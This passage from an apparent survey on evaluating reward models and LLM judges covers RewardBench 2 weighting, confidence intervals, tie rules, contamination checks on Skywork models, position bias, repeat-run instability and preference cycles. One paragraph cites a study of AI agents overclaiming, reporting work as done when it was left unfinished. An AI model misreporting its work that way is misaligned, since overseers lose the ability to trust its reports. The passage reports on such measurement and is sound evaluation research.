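| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B | 97.0 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 48.8 | 90.6 | 80.5 | 85.3 |
| PGRM | 94.2 | 79.4 | 92.9 | 74.0 | 50.6 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
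| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 83.0 |

The leader has only eight billion parameters and comes first under both the official weighting and weighting by items, although its agreement with suspect labels in Land and Bikel's audit may have helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chatbot used as a generative judge, beats QRM by 2.8 points under the official weighting but trails it by 2.6 when weighted by items. Gemini is much better at mathematics and precise instructions, which together make up 18% of the items but a third of the official total.

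Weighting by item and weighting domains equally are both defensible. *Tools for evaluating reward models*, the page for Ai2's software package, explains that item weighting kept very small subsets of the first RewardBench from counting too much. Equal domain weights keep a domain from dominating the score just because its items were easy to collect. But they also make one Ties prompt count as much as almost five Focus prompts and raise Precise Instruction Following from 9% of the total to 17%.

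A judge's accuracy depends on the material it judges. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) splits the first RewardBench into its subsets and finds that language models tend to agree with the labels on code and agree less on adversarial and safety items. Changing the mix of pairs therefore changes a judge's total score, even if its verdict on each pair stays the same. Someone choosing a judge for a mathematics tutor would learn more from the Math column than from either average.

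Published comparisons sometimes mix scores calculated under the two rules. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) tests a method that gives a language model written criteria, and reports that it raises the model's overall RewardBench 2 score from 75.55% to 82.27%. These totals match the paper's domain scores only if each domain is weighted by its number of items. The official rule would give about 70.9% and 79.4%. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the 82.3 beside the Skywork leader's official 84.1, which makes the gap look like 1.8 points. The gap is 4.7 points if both totals follow the official rule and more than six if both are weighted by items.

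### How precise are the scores?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the prompts on which someone might use a judge. If a judge is right on a share $p$ of $n$ items, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 40% on the 160 items in Precise Instruction Following has a 95% confidence interval of ±7.6 points, or about 32 to 48%. Of the 21 leading models in Malik and colleagues' table, 13 score between 35.0 and 46.3% in that domain, so their order there is weak evidence of which models are better. Halving the interval would take four times as many items.

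The total score is more precise because it draws on all the domains. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives about ±2.2 points if the Ties score is treated as an ordinary percentage. Two-thirds of the variance comes from Precise Instruction Following and Ties, which together hold only 14% of the items. Weighting each domain by its number of items would narrow the interval to about ±1.8 points.

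These intervals describe one judge at a time. When two judges are tested on the same items, the difference between their scores depends only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose judge A is right on 67 of 160 items and judge B on 60, a lead of 4.4 points. If A is right on everything B gets right, plus seven more items, the interval for the difference is about ±3.2 points and A is probably better. If A alone is right on 27 items and B alone on 20, the interval is about ±8.4 points and the lead could easily be due to chance. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so readers need the verdicts on individual items to tell which case applies.

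*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) handles this with a paired bootstrap. It draws items at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, to build a new test of the same size, and scores both judges on it. It does this 2,000 times and reports how often the first judge scored higher. This method accounts for both judges being scored on the same items but, like the formula, treats the labels and the judge's instructions as fixed.

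### Rating, choosing and the treatment of ties

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge needs instructions, and it can do the task in several ways. By default, Ai2's software shows the judge all four answers and asks for the best, but it can also have the judge rate each answer separately. The Ties subset always uses ratings because a prompt can have more than 20 answers.

Ties are common when judges rate answers. In Malik and colleagues' paper, a right answer earns half a point if it shares the top mark with one wrong answer, a third if it shares with two, and a quarter if it shares with three. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, which also rates from 1 to 10, counts any shared top mark as wrong. A judge that gives all four answers a 7 therefore scores 25% under the first rule and zero under the second. If the right answer ties with one other for the top mark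 on a fifth of the items, the two scores differ by ten percentage points. Partial credit gives a judge what it would earn on average by breaking ties at random, whereas the strict rule penalises it for failing to separate the answers.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a third procedure on the same items. Its judge compares the right answer with each of the three wrong ones in both orders, making six comparisons. The item counts as a win only if the judge prefers the right answer to all three wrong ones. If the two orders give different verdicts, that pair is a tie. A judge that would correctly pick the best of four answers may therefore fail to win the item if the order changes its verdict on one pair.

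*IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score videos, shows most clearly how much the treatment of ties can change a ranking. VisionReward gives a tie on 21% of the pairs, and PickScore never does. When ties count as wrong, PickScore ranks second and VisionReward seventh. When ties are left out, VisionReward rises to second with 71.3% and PickScore drops to fifth with 69.7%. Leaving out ties rewards a judge for abstaining on difficult pairs, which is reasonable if a person will review those pairs but misleading if the system has to choose an answer.

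### The instructions given to the judge

Malik and colleagues tested each generative judge with both choosing and rating, and reported the better result to give these models their best chance. This biases the scores slightly upward, because the better result is partly due to luck. If both methods were equally good and each total had an independent standard error of 1.1 points, reporting the better one would add about 0.6 points on average. A developer who tried 20 equally good prompts and reported the best would add about two points. The actual increases would be smaller because all the results come from the same items, so their errors are correlated. Choosing the prompt on separate items avoids the bias.

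Better instructions can have a much larger effect. *Beyond Rubrics* tests the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the five domains other than Ties. With a plain prompt, the model averaged 68.3%. With a page of guidance for each domain, the same model averaged 86.8%. Its Safety score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, and its Precise Instruction Following score from 45.0% to 76.1%. On the first RewardBench, similar guidance raised the average only from 89.7% to 93.8%. The gap between the benchmarks therefore shrank from 21 points to seven, so much of this judge's drop was due to the prompt.

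That 86.8% is higher than the official leader's average of 84.1%, or 84.7% without Ties, but the scores aren't directly comparable. A language model wrote the guidance after studying 100 labelled items from each domain, and the test used the remaining items. In Safety, for example, such guidance can specify when refusal counts as the better answer on the benchmark, which a plain prompt leaves open. Only 60 items remained in Precise Instruction Following, so the 76.1% score there has an interval of about ±11 points. Averaging three runs, as *Beyond Rubrics* does, reduces the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few items.

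Extra guidance can lower a judge's score. The average score of Qwen3-8B, a smaller language model, fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote its own criteria for each prompt and then judged by them. The criteria were often incomplete or too rigid because the model wrote them before seeing the answers.

Differences in procedure also make results hard to compare across papers. RRM-32B, a reward model that reasons in text, scores 60.2% in *Beyond Rubrics* and 70.1% in *Skill-RM*. *Beyond Rubrics* omits the Ties domain, but this can't explain the whole difference, since even a perfect score there would raise its average only to 66.9%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the choice of items or from how each team ran the model.

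### Faults in the software

Scalar reward models avoid the problem of prompt wording, but their results can still vary with the setup. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who ran Ai2's software on a separate collection of preference pairs. The user changed only the batch size, which is the number of texts processed at once and should not affect the scores. One reward model's measured accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three. The increase from one to three is about 50 more correct verdicts on the 985 pairs in the test.

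RewardBench investigated the cause and found several faults in the models and the software library that runs them. When a DeBERTa-type model received five identical texts in one batch, it scored the first −1.98 and the others between −2.57 and −2.74. Another model's software cut off the end of long texts, including the marker at which the model should produce its score. A standard reward model needs exactly one output, but many published ones were set up with more, so it was unclear which number was the score.

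The chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the answer, is another source of error. A reward model given the wrong template still returns a score, so the tester may not notice the mistake. The user who reported the problem had run the model with the wrong template.

The team stopped the software from cutting texts short and changed where it adds the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. With these changes and the correct template, the model's accuracy stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% at batch sizes from 1 to 20. A stronger, correctly configured model still varied between 76.4% and 77.6%. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, which can reverse a verdict when two answers have nearly equal scores. Interconnects suggests that models with larger gaps between the scores of chosen and rejected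 answers should be less sensitive, and calls an error of 1 to 3% unavoidable on most results.

That error is separate from the sampling error, because it appears even when the items stay the same. On RewardBench 2, it is as large as the difference between second and fifth place in the official table. Two models with close scores should therefore be compared using the same software version, template and batch size. Ideally, the comparison should also be repeated at several batch sizes to show whether their order holds.

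## Does a high score show skill or familiarity with the test?

A judge can score well on a correctly labelled, carefully run benchmark and still be poor at judging new answers. Its training data may have contained test items, or its developers may have selected among many versions by benchmark score. The benchmark's preferred answers may also share some feature unrelated to quality.

### How a score can rise without better judgement

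Training on the test items raises scores most directly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this effect with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that answers questions. One copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of every item in six benchmarks, for a total of 13,735 examples. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, and the clean copy averaged 42.5%. On one mathematics test, the contaminated copy scored 44.5%, while a copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 37.5%. The experiment did not involve reward models, but a reward model has less to memorise, since it only has to learn which of two texts should score higher.

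Developers usually look for overlap by searching the training data for sequences of words that also occur in the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which reviews earlier research on the problem, notes that this search can miss paraphrased items and data sets derived from a benchmark but worded differently.

Choosing among versions of a reward model by their benchmark scores can inflate the winner's score even if the training data doesn't overlap with the benchmark. If a developer trains many reward models and keeps the one that does best on RewardBench, part of its lead is probably luck, as with the best of many judge prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, because information about the benchmark leaks into the developer's decisions, even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

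A judge can also score well by relying on a superficial feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. If every chosen answer in a test ended with a full stop and no rejected answer did, a judge that simply preferred answers ending in a full stop would score 100%. Keeping test items out of the training data does not prevent this, because a judge can learn the same preference from other training data.

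### RewardBench near its ceiling

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues argue that RewardBench is no longer useful for comparing the best reward models, partly because top scores had passed 95%, leaving little room for improvement. The room may be even smaller than those scores imply, because Land and Bikel's audit suggests that up to 4% of the labels are wrong, which would limit a perfect judge to about 96%.

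The leading models had also become very similar. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench were built on the same base model or trained on nearly the same data.

Wang and colleagues' other reason is that some items contain clues. In the mathematics items, the chosen solution puts its result in a box (`\boxed{}`), while the rejected one gives it after the heading "# Answer". A judge that prefers boxes can get these items right without checking the mathematics. Mathematics makes up half of the Reasoning section, so if the judge would otherwise guess on these items, this preference could raise its official total by up to 5.6 points.

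This criticism concerns the format of the solutions, but authorship could also reveal which one was chosen. People wrote the chosen solutions and a model wrote the rejected ones, so differences in vocabulary or layout could still distinguish them if both used the same format.

Exchanging the two formats should push a judge that looks for the box below 50%, but should not lower the score of one that checks the mathematics. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes such an exchange as one of 28 changes in *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark that alters test items without changing which answer is better. *reWordBench* reports that leading reward models sometimes fall well below chance on altered items, and suggests that progress on standard benchmarks may partly be overfitting.

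Wang and colleagues also object that GPT-4 labelled some Chat Hard pairs. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, which may share its errors.

They recommended RM-Bench as a replacement. The best published score on it was only 70.1% at the time, but within months a reward model from Skywork AI scored 96.0%.

### The Skywork reward models

Skywork released its first preference set, about 80,000 pairs selected from 378,000 public ones, in September 2024. A 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on it took first place on RewardBench with 93.8%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the RewardBench team then told them about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

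The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a data set written by Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then writes the user's question. The RewardBench team suspected that Meta had trained Llama on prompts that also occur in RewardBench, and that Llama had reproduced them from memory. This is plausible because some RewardBench prompts came from Alpaca, a widely used training set.

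The team's script looks for shared sequences of at least seven words. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two older collections.

| Training set | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, second version | 445 | 460 |

The problem was not limited to Skywork, because many other models on the leaderboard had trained on the two older collections. The script compared only prompts, so a match does not show that a model's training data also contained the benchmark's two answers or the label marking the better one.

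For the second version, Skywork removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which left about 77,000 pairs. After retraining, the 27-billion-parameter model rose from 93.8% to 94.3% and a smaller one from 92.5% to 93.1%. Both should have done worse if the overlap had inflated their scores. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's labels.

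The comparison is not entirely like-for-like because the original models trained for two full passes over the data, while the retrained ones stopped training based on validation results. On Chat Hard, the larger model also lost 1.5 points, although the smaller one gained 1.1. Still, these results don't indicate that the overlap raised the total scores.

Overfitting through selection is harder to rule out. Skywork filtered its data further and reached 96.3%, then added 20,000 pairs and reached 96.8%. Liu and colleagues did not release these models and wrote that it was unclear whether the higher scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

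In July 2025, Skywork announced its V2 series, eight scalar reward models trained on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million. The largest Llama version, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. An experimental "40M version", also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6% and beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks. On JudgeBench, whose pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer, the 40M version scored 83.4%, below the 86.2% of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting.

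*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes two rounds of decontamination. The first removed every training pair that shared a sequence of 13 words with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. The second searched for sequences of five to 13 words and covered the answers as well as the prompts. A language model then reviewed the matches to separate real overlap from common phrases, and found no real overlap. This search is stricter than the one Skywork used in 2024, but it still depends on shared wording.

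The same paper advises developers to watch their benchmark scores while adding data and to stop when the gains become small. This is a reasonable way to control costs, but it lets the benchmarks influence the model.

RewardBench 2 offers a partial check, because it came out in June 2025 and Skywork had tracked its own progress on the other six benchmarks. The 40M version beats INF-ORM by 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.6 on RM-Bench and 13.2 on JudgeBench. The smaller lead on RewardBench 2 could come from familiarity with the older tests, but the tests also differ in difficulty. The 40M version makes 43% fewer errors than INF-ORM on RewardBench 2 and 44% fewer on JudgeBench, so by this measure its lead on the newest test is not unusually small.

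### The JudgeBench template test

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) doubted Skywork's V2 results because they showed a small model leading on so many different tests. Wang develops competing reward models himself and led the work on HelpSteer3-Preference. He was especially surprised by the model's JudgeBench score, which rivalled those of reasoning models that write thousands of words before each verdict. Skywork had not released its V2 training data, so he could not search it for test items and looked for indirect evidence instead.

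Wang used JudgeBench's 154 knowledge items, from an exam called MMLU-Pro. Their prompts end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the final answer five times, for example "KKKKK". The exam itself has no such instruction. Wang deleted it from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still included its choice, so the same answers were correct. He then ran five Skywork models of about eight billion parameters on both versions.

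| Model | Original (%) | Without the five letters (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1, 40M version | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| 2024 model, first data version | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| 2024 model, second data version | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

Each item is worth 0.65 points, so the 40M version lost a net 21 items and the others lost about seven to nine. The 40M version went from 5.8 points ahead of the standard V2 Llama model to 3.2 points behind it. Any gain on these items from the extra training data depended on the template.

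All five models depend on it to some degree. The first 2024 model came out before JudgeBench's publication in October 2024, so its 5.5-point drop probably isn't due to having seen the benchmark. The drop may occur because scalar reward models produce their score at the end of the text, so removing letters near the end can affect the score.

The 40M version's larger drop is less certain than it looks, because Wang published only totals, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. Treating the two models' changes as independent, the 95% interval for the nine-point difference between their drops is about ±6 points if the 40M version changed its verdict on only 21 items and the standard version on only seven. If each model also changed ten more verdicts in each direction, the interval would be about ±10 points and the difference could be due to chance.

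Even if the difference is real, it does not prove that Skywork trained on JudgeBench. The model could have learned the five-letter pattern from other data that used the same instruction, or learned to use the repeated letters to find the final answer. Wang says that training on the test is possible but not certain, and calls the design imperfect. Adding the instruction to new exam questions would help separate these explanations. If the 40M version also did much better with the template there, it would have learned the template. If the template helped only on JudgeBench's own questions, the model more likely memorised them.

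Wang also suggests that the base model may have contributed. After training on the same 26 million pairs, the eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 6.5 points more than its Qwen3 counterpart, although Llama 3.1 is about a year older. He reports gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, but these match the scores of the 40M version, which had additional training data. With equal data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points. But among the smaller models, the three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged slightly less than the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

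Base models can contain test material. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 language-model benchmarks and found base models that reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. The models' ranking changed when the leaked items earned no credit. It is unknown whether Llama 3.1's training data included the reward-model benchmarks.

Two Skywork experiments also provide evidence of real skill. On Skywork's own private test, the standard V2 Llama model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That test may follow the same labelling rules as the training data, which would favour Skywork's model. Skywork also used the same Llama model for RLHF, and the resulting chatbots beat those trained with its 2024 reward models. Neither experiment included the 40M version, which had the largest drop in Wang's test.

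### Private tests, new prompts and open training data

Wang proposes benchmarks with private data, like the SEAL leaderboards run by the company Scale AI, so that developers cannot train on the test items. If a reward model's weights are public, the organisers can run it on their own computers without sharing the items. To test a judge that runs only on its developer's servers, they have to send the items to that developer.

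Private tests have other weaknesses. A developer who submits many versions can still choose among them by their scores, so organisers need to limit submissions. Outsiders also cannot check the labels. Land and Bikel were able to find hundreds of doubtful labels because the items they checked were public. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) mentions a compromise in which the items are public and only the correct answers are hidden. This gives weak protection for preference pairs, because anyone who has both responses can use a strong model to pick the better one, which will usually match the hidden label.

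New prompts protect a test without secrecy, but only for a time. RewardBench 2 used previously unpublished prompts, which became available for training once Ai2 released them. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, keeps adding problems and records when each appeared, so testers can use only those newer than the model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar rule to whole benchmarks, using only those released no more than one month before its base model. This limits what the base model could have seen, but not what later preference data might contain. New items may also be easier or harder than the ones they replace, and they will have label errors of their own. Older models must be run on the new test before anyone can measure progress.

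Outsiders can check open training data for overlap with the benchmark. The RewardBench team could find the overlap in Skywork's first set because the data were public, but for V2 they would have to rely on Skywork's own search. Wang argues that this puts open developers at a disadvantage. RewardBench's leaderboard marked models with known contamination, which gives developers a reason to hide their data. He suggests labelling every model as open-source, open-weight or closed, so that readers can also see which developers withhold their data.

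Even when developers list their training data, readers must take some of it on trust. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models, points out that outsiders can rarely afford to retrain a large model to check such a list. Retraining a reward model on 80,000 pairs costs much less, but its base model may come from a company that does not publish its training data. A list of training data also does not show how many versions the developer tried before choosing one.

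None of these measures removes clues from the test itself. A private set of new questions that used JudgeBench's template would still reward a judge that relies on the five letters. To deal with that, benchmark makers have to either give both answers the same form or, as Wang did, report scores on an altered copy of the test alongside the original scores.

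## Does a judge give the same verdict when it is asked again?

Removing a template changes the answers, so a lower score can have several explanations. A tester can instead leave the answers unchanged and swap their order, repeat the same query, or add a third answer to check whether the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. None of these three tests requires labels, so labelling errors cannot distort the results.

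| Test | Metric | Random guesser | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | Order-flip rate: the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer after the swap | 50% | near 0% |
| Repeat the query | Run-to-run flip rate: how often two runs on the same item give different verdicts | 50% | near 0% |
| Compare three answers | Cycle rate: the share of triples in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse | 25% | 0% |

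The 25% comes from counting. Three comparisons have eight possible sets of verdicts, and two of them are cycles.

Scalar reward models pass because they score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the verdict and the rankings can't form a cycle. Repeated runs can differ only through rounding and software faults, like those behind the batch-size problem in Ai2's software. The three tests therefore matter mostly for generative judges.

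Consistent verdicts are weak evidence of accuracy. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested CLM-v0.1-8B, a model that picks the answer whose internal representation best matches the question. Changing the order of the answers changed its verdict on 0.02% of items, all of them exact ties in its scores. Yet it was right on only 50.8% of RM-Bench and 47.5% of JudgeBench, about the same as random guessing.

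### Swapping the answers

Suppose a generative judge is right on 90% of pairs when the better answer comes first and on 50% when it comes second. It scores 70% when the order is random, but it is right in both orders on only 40% to 50% of pairs. The share is at most 50% because the judge is right on only half the pairs when the better answer comes second. It is at least 40% because the judge's errors in the two orders, 10% and 50%, together cover at most 60% of pairs.

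| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 50% | 40% |
| Verdict changes with the order | 40% | 60% |
| Wrong in both orders | 10% | 0% |

Another judge that is right on the same 70% of pairs in both orders would also score 70%. Shuffling the answers once is a fair way to compute the average, because position helps the better answer as often as it hurts it. But each judge sees each pair only once, so the score doesn't show whether its verdict would change if the order were reversed. If someone used the two judges to label training data, 40 to 60% of the first judge's labels would depend on the order in which it saw the answers.

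A tester who shuffled only once can still split the results by position and find the gap between 90% and 50%. This gap measures position bias, but it can understate how often verdicts change. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first on a share $f$ of pairs, and whichever comes second on a share $s$, then

$$\text{accuracy gap} = f - s, \qquad \text{order-flip rate} = f + s.$$

A judge with $f = s = 20\%$ has no gap at all and still changes its verdict on 40% of pairs.

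Nandakishore ran both kinds of judge with the answers in both orders on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Qwen3-8B, a small language model answering without a reasoning phase, changed its verdict on 21.9% of items. Skywork's V2 reward model, which is the same size, changed its verdict on 0.19%, presumably where two scores were almost equal. Order also affected GPT-4o, a larger model, which tended to favour the earlier answer under every scoring scale in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges on programming tasks and found all of them sensitive to changes such as the order of the answers.

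A swap test with one run in each order also picks up random variation, since some verdicts would have changed even without the swap. Repeating the query in the same order shows how often this happens.

### JudgeBench and its two-order rule

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) builds changes in answer order into its score. Its final pairs come from questions with checkable answers: 154 from the MMLU-Pro exam, 98 from reasoning puzzles, 56 from mathematics competitions and 42 from programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the team kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. GPT-4o-mini checked the automatic grading so that a correct answer in an unusual format would not count as wrong.

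The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so they look alike. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so a judge gains nothing by preferring longer answers. The method puts a model at a disadvantage when it judges its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers.

Each generative judge compares every pair in both orders. It is scored as correct if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and two ties count as wrong.

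Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing, but under this rule that score depends on how a judge guesses. A judge that picks at random each time it sees a pair is right both times on 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. Only a judge that guesses once per pair and keeps that guess scores 50%, as a scalar reward model with random scores would. GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt is therefore not evidence that it was guessing.

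The rule also affects comparisons between kinds of judge. Skywork's eight-billion-parameter generative judge scored 53.4%, while the company's reward model built on the same Llama 3.1 model scored 62.3%. The generative judge contradicted itself on 18.9% of pairs, with no ties or unreadable verdicts. It was right 62.9% of the time when each order is counted separately, so the nine-point gap comes entirely from its inconsistency. That is a fault in a judge run once per pair, but a user who runs both orders can spot the contradictions and send those pairs to a person.

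The scores from 2024 and early 2025 are out of date, and more recent results were obtained under different rules. Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a page that collects published results, gives no protocol for its figures.

| Judge | Source | Rule | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | Tan and colleagues | both orders | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | Tan and colleagues | both orders | 56.6 |
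| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tan and colleagues | both orders | 64.3 |
| o3-mini, high setting | Tan and colleagues | both orders | 80.9 |
| Skywork 27B reward model, 2024 | Tan and colleagues | order irrelevant | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nandakishore, October 2026 | each showing counts | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Nandakishore, October 2026 | one order | 61.5 |
| Skywork V2 8B reward model | Nandakishore, October 2026 | order irrelevant | 76.4 |
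| DeepSeek-V3 | Wizwand, January 2026 | not stated | 84.2 |

The two reward models are the easiest to compare across years, although Nandakishore tested only 70% of the items. The Qwen scores would be lower under the two-order rule, and both models had only 64 tokens for each verdict, too few to work through a problem. None of these results covers the leading commercial models of 2026. For o3-mini, Skywork reports 86.2%, which matches the unweighted average of JudgeBench's four categories, while Tan and colleagues report 80.9%, which counts every pair equally.

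### Repeating the same query

Language models normally choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. Many developers therefore expect a judge at temperature zero to repeat its verdicts exactly.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested this by running four judges on one cloud platform ten times each, at temperature zero, on stored answers. The flip rate for an item is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so if seven runs favour one answer and three the other, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 47%. A change from a win to a tie also counts as a flip. The judge's overall rate is the average over all items.

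On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, the judges compared answers from ten models with answers from an early version of GPT-4. The flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's changes were concentrated on a few items. On items where its verdict changed at all, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed, which implies that roughly 12% of items had at least one change in ten runs.

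The flip rate also depends on what the judge is comparing. In an earlier trial on 80 prompts, Haiku compared two closely related Gemini models and had a flip rate of 2.9%, over 20 times its rate in comparisons against the old GPT-4. The output format also changed between the two experiments, but the similar quality of the Gemini answers is the likelier cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern with Jev, a model that gives a probability instead of a written verdict. Over five runs, Jev's verdicts changed only on items where its average probability was within 0.1 of an even split.

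*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found far more variation in GPT-4.1, which judged two models' stored answers to 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard, again at temperature zero. Repeating the run unchanged moved the total by about one point but changed the result (win, tie or loss) on 106 prompts (21.2%). The changes went in both directions, so they almost cancelled out in the total.

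Some judges are more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The judge had to decide whether an agent had admitted to leaving work unfinished, which may be easier than choosing the better of two good answers.

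How much this variation matters depends on how the verdicts are used. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the best model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. With the less stable Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Single verdicts used as training labels carry the full item-level instability because they are not averaged. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) adds that a forced choice between two answers can overstate the evidence that they differ in quality.

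The cause is uncertain. Ayyagari suspects, but did not test, that cloud servers group requests differently from run to run, which changes how numbers are rounded and which parts of a model process a request. If the platform sometimes returned stored results instead of running the judge again, the true flip rates are even higher.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A judge can give the same verdict every time it is asked and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Benchmarks made of preference pairs cannot detect such cycles because they never compare three answers to the same prompt.

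Cycles matter when a system picks the best of several answers through a knockout. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the winner depends on which pair it compares first, because the answer left out of that comparison always wins. Cycles can also affect leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent, since a different opponent could produce a different ranking.

Position bias alone can create a cycle in a judge's verdicts. If a judge always picks the first answer and sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though it has no preference among the answers. A test for cycles should therefore present each pair in both orders and combine the two verdicts before checking triples.

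*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looked for cycles, where a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, among three models' answers to the same instruction. It used trios with large and small differences in strength, such as GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had won 51.3%, 26.5% and 25.6% of their comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard. The pattern of cycles across trios was the same whether or not small preferences were counted as ties. According to *ELSPR* (2025), which builds on this research, even GPT-4 produces significant numbers of cycles, and six different prompts brought little improvement.

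*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that judges produced more cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) when they ranked two answers directly than when they scored them. The weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, produced more cycles than GPT-4o. With direct ranking, letting the judge reason before its verdict raised accuracy but also produced more cycles, so a judge with fewer cycles is not always more accurate.

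Scoring each answer separately removes cycles, but a judge can score one answer higher and then prefer the other when it compares the two directly. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and adds a training stage that rewards a judge for giving consistent verdicts across the two formats. The fully trained judge matched 76.8% of the human labels in a test set, compared with 74.5% for a version without that stage. A later section covers similar training for image judges.

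### What averaging can and cannot correct

If a judge's verdicts vary, an obvious remedy is to ask several times and average. Suppose the mark $s_j$ that a judge gives an answer in run $j$ is

$$s_j = q + b + e_j,$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $b$ is the judge's bias for or against this kind of answer, and $e_j$ is an error that varies at random from run to run. Over $k$ independent runs, the average is $q + b + \bar{e}$. The variance of $\bar{e}$ is the single-run variance divided by $k$, so the random part shrinks towards zero while $b$ stays the same.

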